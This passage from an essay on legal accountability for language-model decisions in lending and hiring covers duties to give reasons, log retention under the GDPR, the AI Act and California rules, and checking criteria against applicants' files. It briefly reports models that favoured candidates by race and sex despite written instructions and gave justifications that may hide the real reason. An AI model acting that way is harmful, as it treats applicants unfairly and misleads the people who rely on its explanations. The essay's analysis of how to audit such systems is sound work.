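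A prompted model does not assign points to each factor that the lender could compare. The lender could delete the income from the applicant's file, then the employment history, and see how the probabilities change, but the separate effects may not sum to the effect of deleting both. It also could not safely send her the model's own justification, which might omit a principal reason. A scorecard fits this law much better, with the model used only to fill it in.

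The duty to give reasons still appears to be in force. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, proposed changes to the regulation in November 2025, but they concerned other subjects, such as how to establish discrimination.

Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. This includes the inputs and outputs of a decision, as well as data used to adapt a system to the employer. For a model that screens CVs, the rule seems to cover the CV and the label, and probably the prompt.

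A lender must give a refused borrower reasons even if it has no detailed log. California's retention rule requires employers to keep the log but not to explain it, and New York City's Local Law 144 requires only yearly statistics and a notice. A rejected candidate in California might therefore learn nothing until she brings a discrimination claim. Her lawyer could then run altered copies of her CV through the system, if the model still exists.

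### How long to keep the log

A full log contains personal documents such as letters and bank statements. The GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for a purpose and forbids keeping them in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. But it also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they have complied, which is difficult once they have deleted the evidence.

The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period doesn't resolve this, because data protection law takes precedence over it and disputes often last much longer. OQ complained to the authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. CK won her first case in 2019 and was still trying to enforce the judgment in 2025. A bank that deleted her file after six months could not have tested what would have changed the result.

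The organisation can avoid much of the conflict by setting different retention periods for different parts of the log. Prompts, model versions, settings and approvals contain little information about applicants, so it can keep them for many years. The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years. The organisation can keep the applicant's documents, which are more sensitive, until the time for complaints has passed.

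Suppose a bank refuses 100,000 applications a year, allows 12 months for complaints, and receives complaints about 2,000 of the refusals. It could keep the documents in those 2,000 cases until each dispute ends and delete the rest after 13 months. An applicant who first suspects discrimination after two years might still learn from the log which label she received and from which version of the system, but nobody could run her file again. Whether 13 months is long enough depends on how soon people usually discover that something went wrong, which is a reason for the bank to tell applicants about the software when it refuses them.

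Regulators can also require longer storage. The European Union's 2026 amendments allow the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, to order operators within its remit to keep all data it considers necessary to check compliance.

Checking for bias also requires other people's data. The expert in Vienna wanted a year of other customers' scores so that CK could see whether the company had applied the same rule to everyone. Under the CJEU's ruling, the company would show such data to an authority or a court, which would decide how much CK could see. The 2026 amendments allow providers and deployers of AI systems in general to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An organisation may need that data to compare error rates between ethnic groups, but usually does not need it to test a model by swapping surnames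 on otherwise identical letters.

### Reasons at the level of criteria

One could argue that none of this requires anyone to understand how a model works internally. The CJEU asked for procedure and principles, and it rejected the full algorithm as an explanation. When a loan officer refuses someone a loan, the bank can explain its lending criteria and how the officer applied them without explaining how the officer's mind works. An applicant who knows the criteria can object that the bank used the wrong income, that a criterion is unfair, or that nobody followed the procedure. These are the usual grounds for contesting a decision, and the judge in the grants case needed nothing more to find the cancellations unlawful.

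The argument is sound for conventional software, where the same code states a rule and carries it out. But a prompt is part of the model's input, and shows only what the bank told the model to do. In the hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks, several models favoured candidates by race and sex despite written instructions against bias. A bank that explains its refusal by quoting its prompt may therefore describe principles that the model did not apply. CK seems to have had a similar experience with "equal weighting".

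How serious the objection is depends on the criteria. Suppose the prompt defines "high risk" as repayments above 40% of income or a missed payment in the past year. Loan officers check 400 old files by hand and find that 200 meet this definition. The model labels 188 of those "high risk", along with 14 of the other 200. For those 14 people, the bank's explanation would be false, and anyone with their files could prove it by checking their income, repayments and missed payments.

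For the other 188, the explanation matches the file, but something else may have caused the model to assign the label. The bank can deal with this by having an officer or an ordinary program confirm the 40% or the missed payment before it refuses anyone. The bank would then be applying its criteria when it decides to refuse, so the reason it gives would be the real one. This check would make refusals explicable, but it would not make the treatment of applicants equal, because the 12 whom the model missed would still get loans that the criteria rule out.

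This remedy fails if the criterion is something like "appears financially irresponsible". An officer who checks such a label can only add a second opinion, and she may find reasons to agree with the first. An organisation that wants to justify its decisions by criteria therefore needs criteria that a person can check against the file. The benefits office's definition of "urgent" could be checked this way. The woman's letter met that definition, so she could contest the label without knowing what had produced it.
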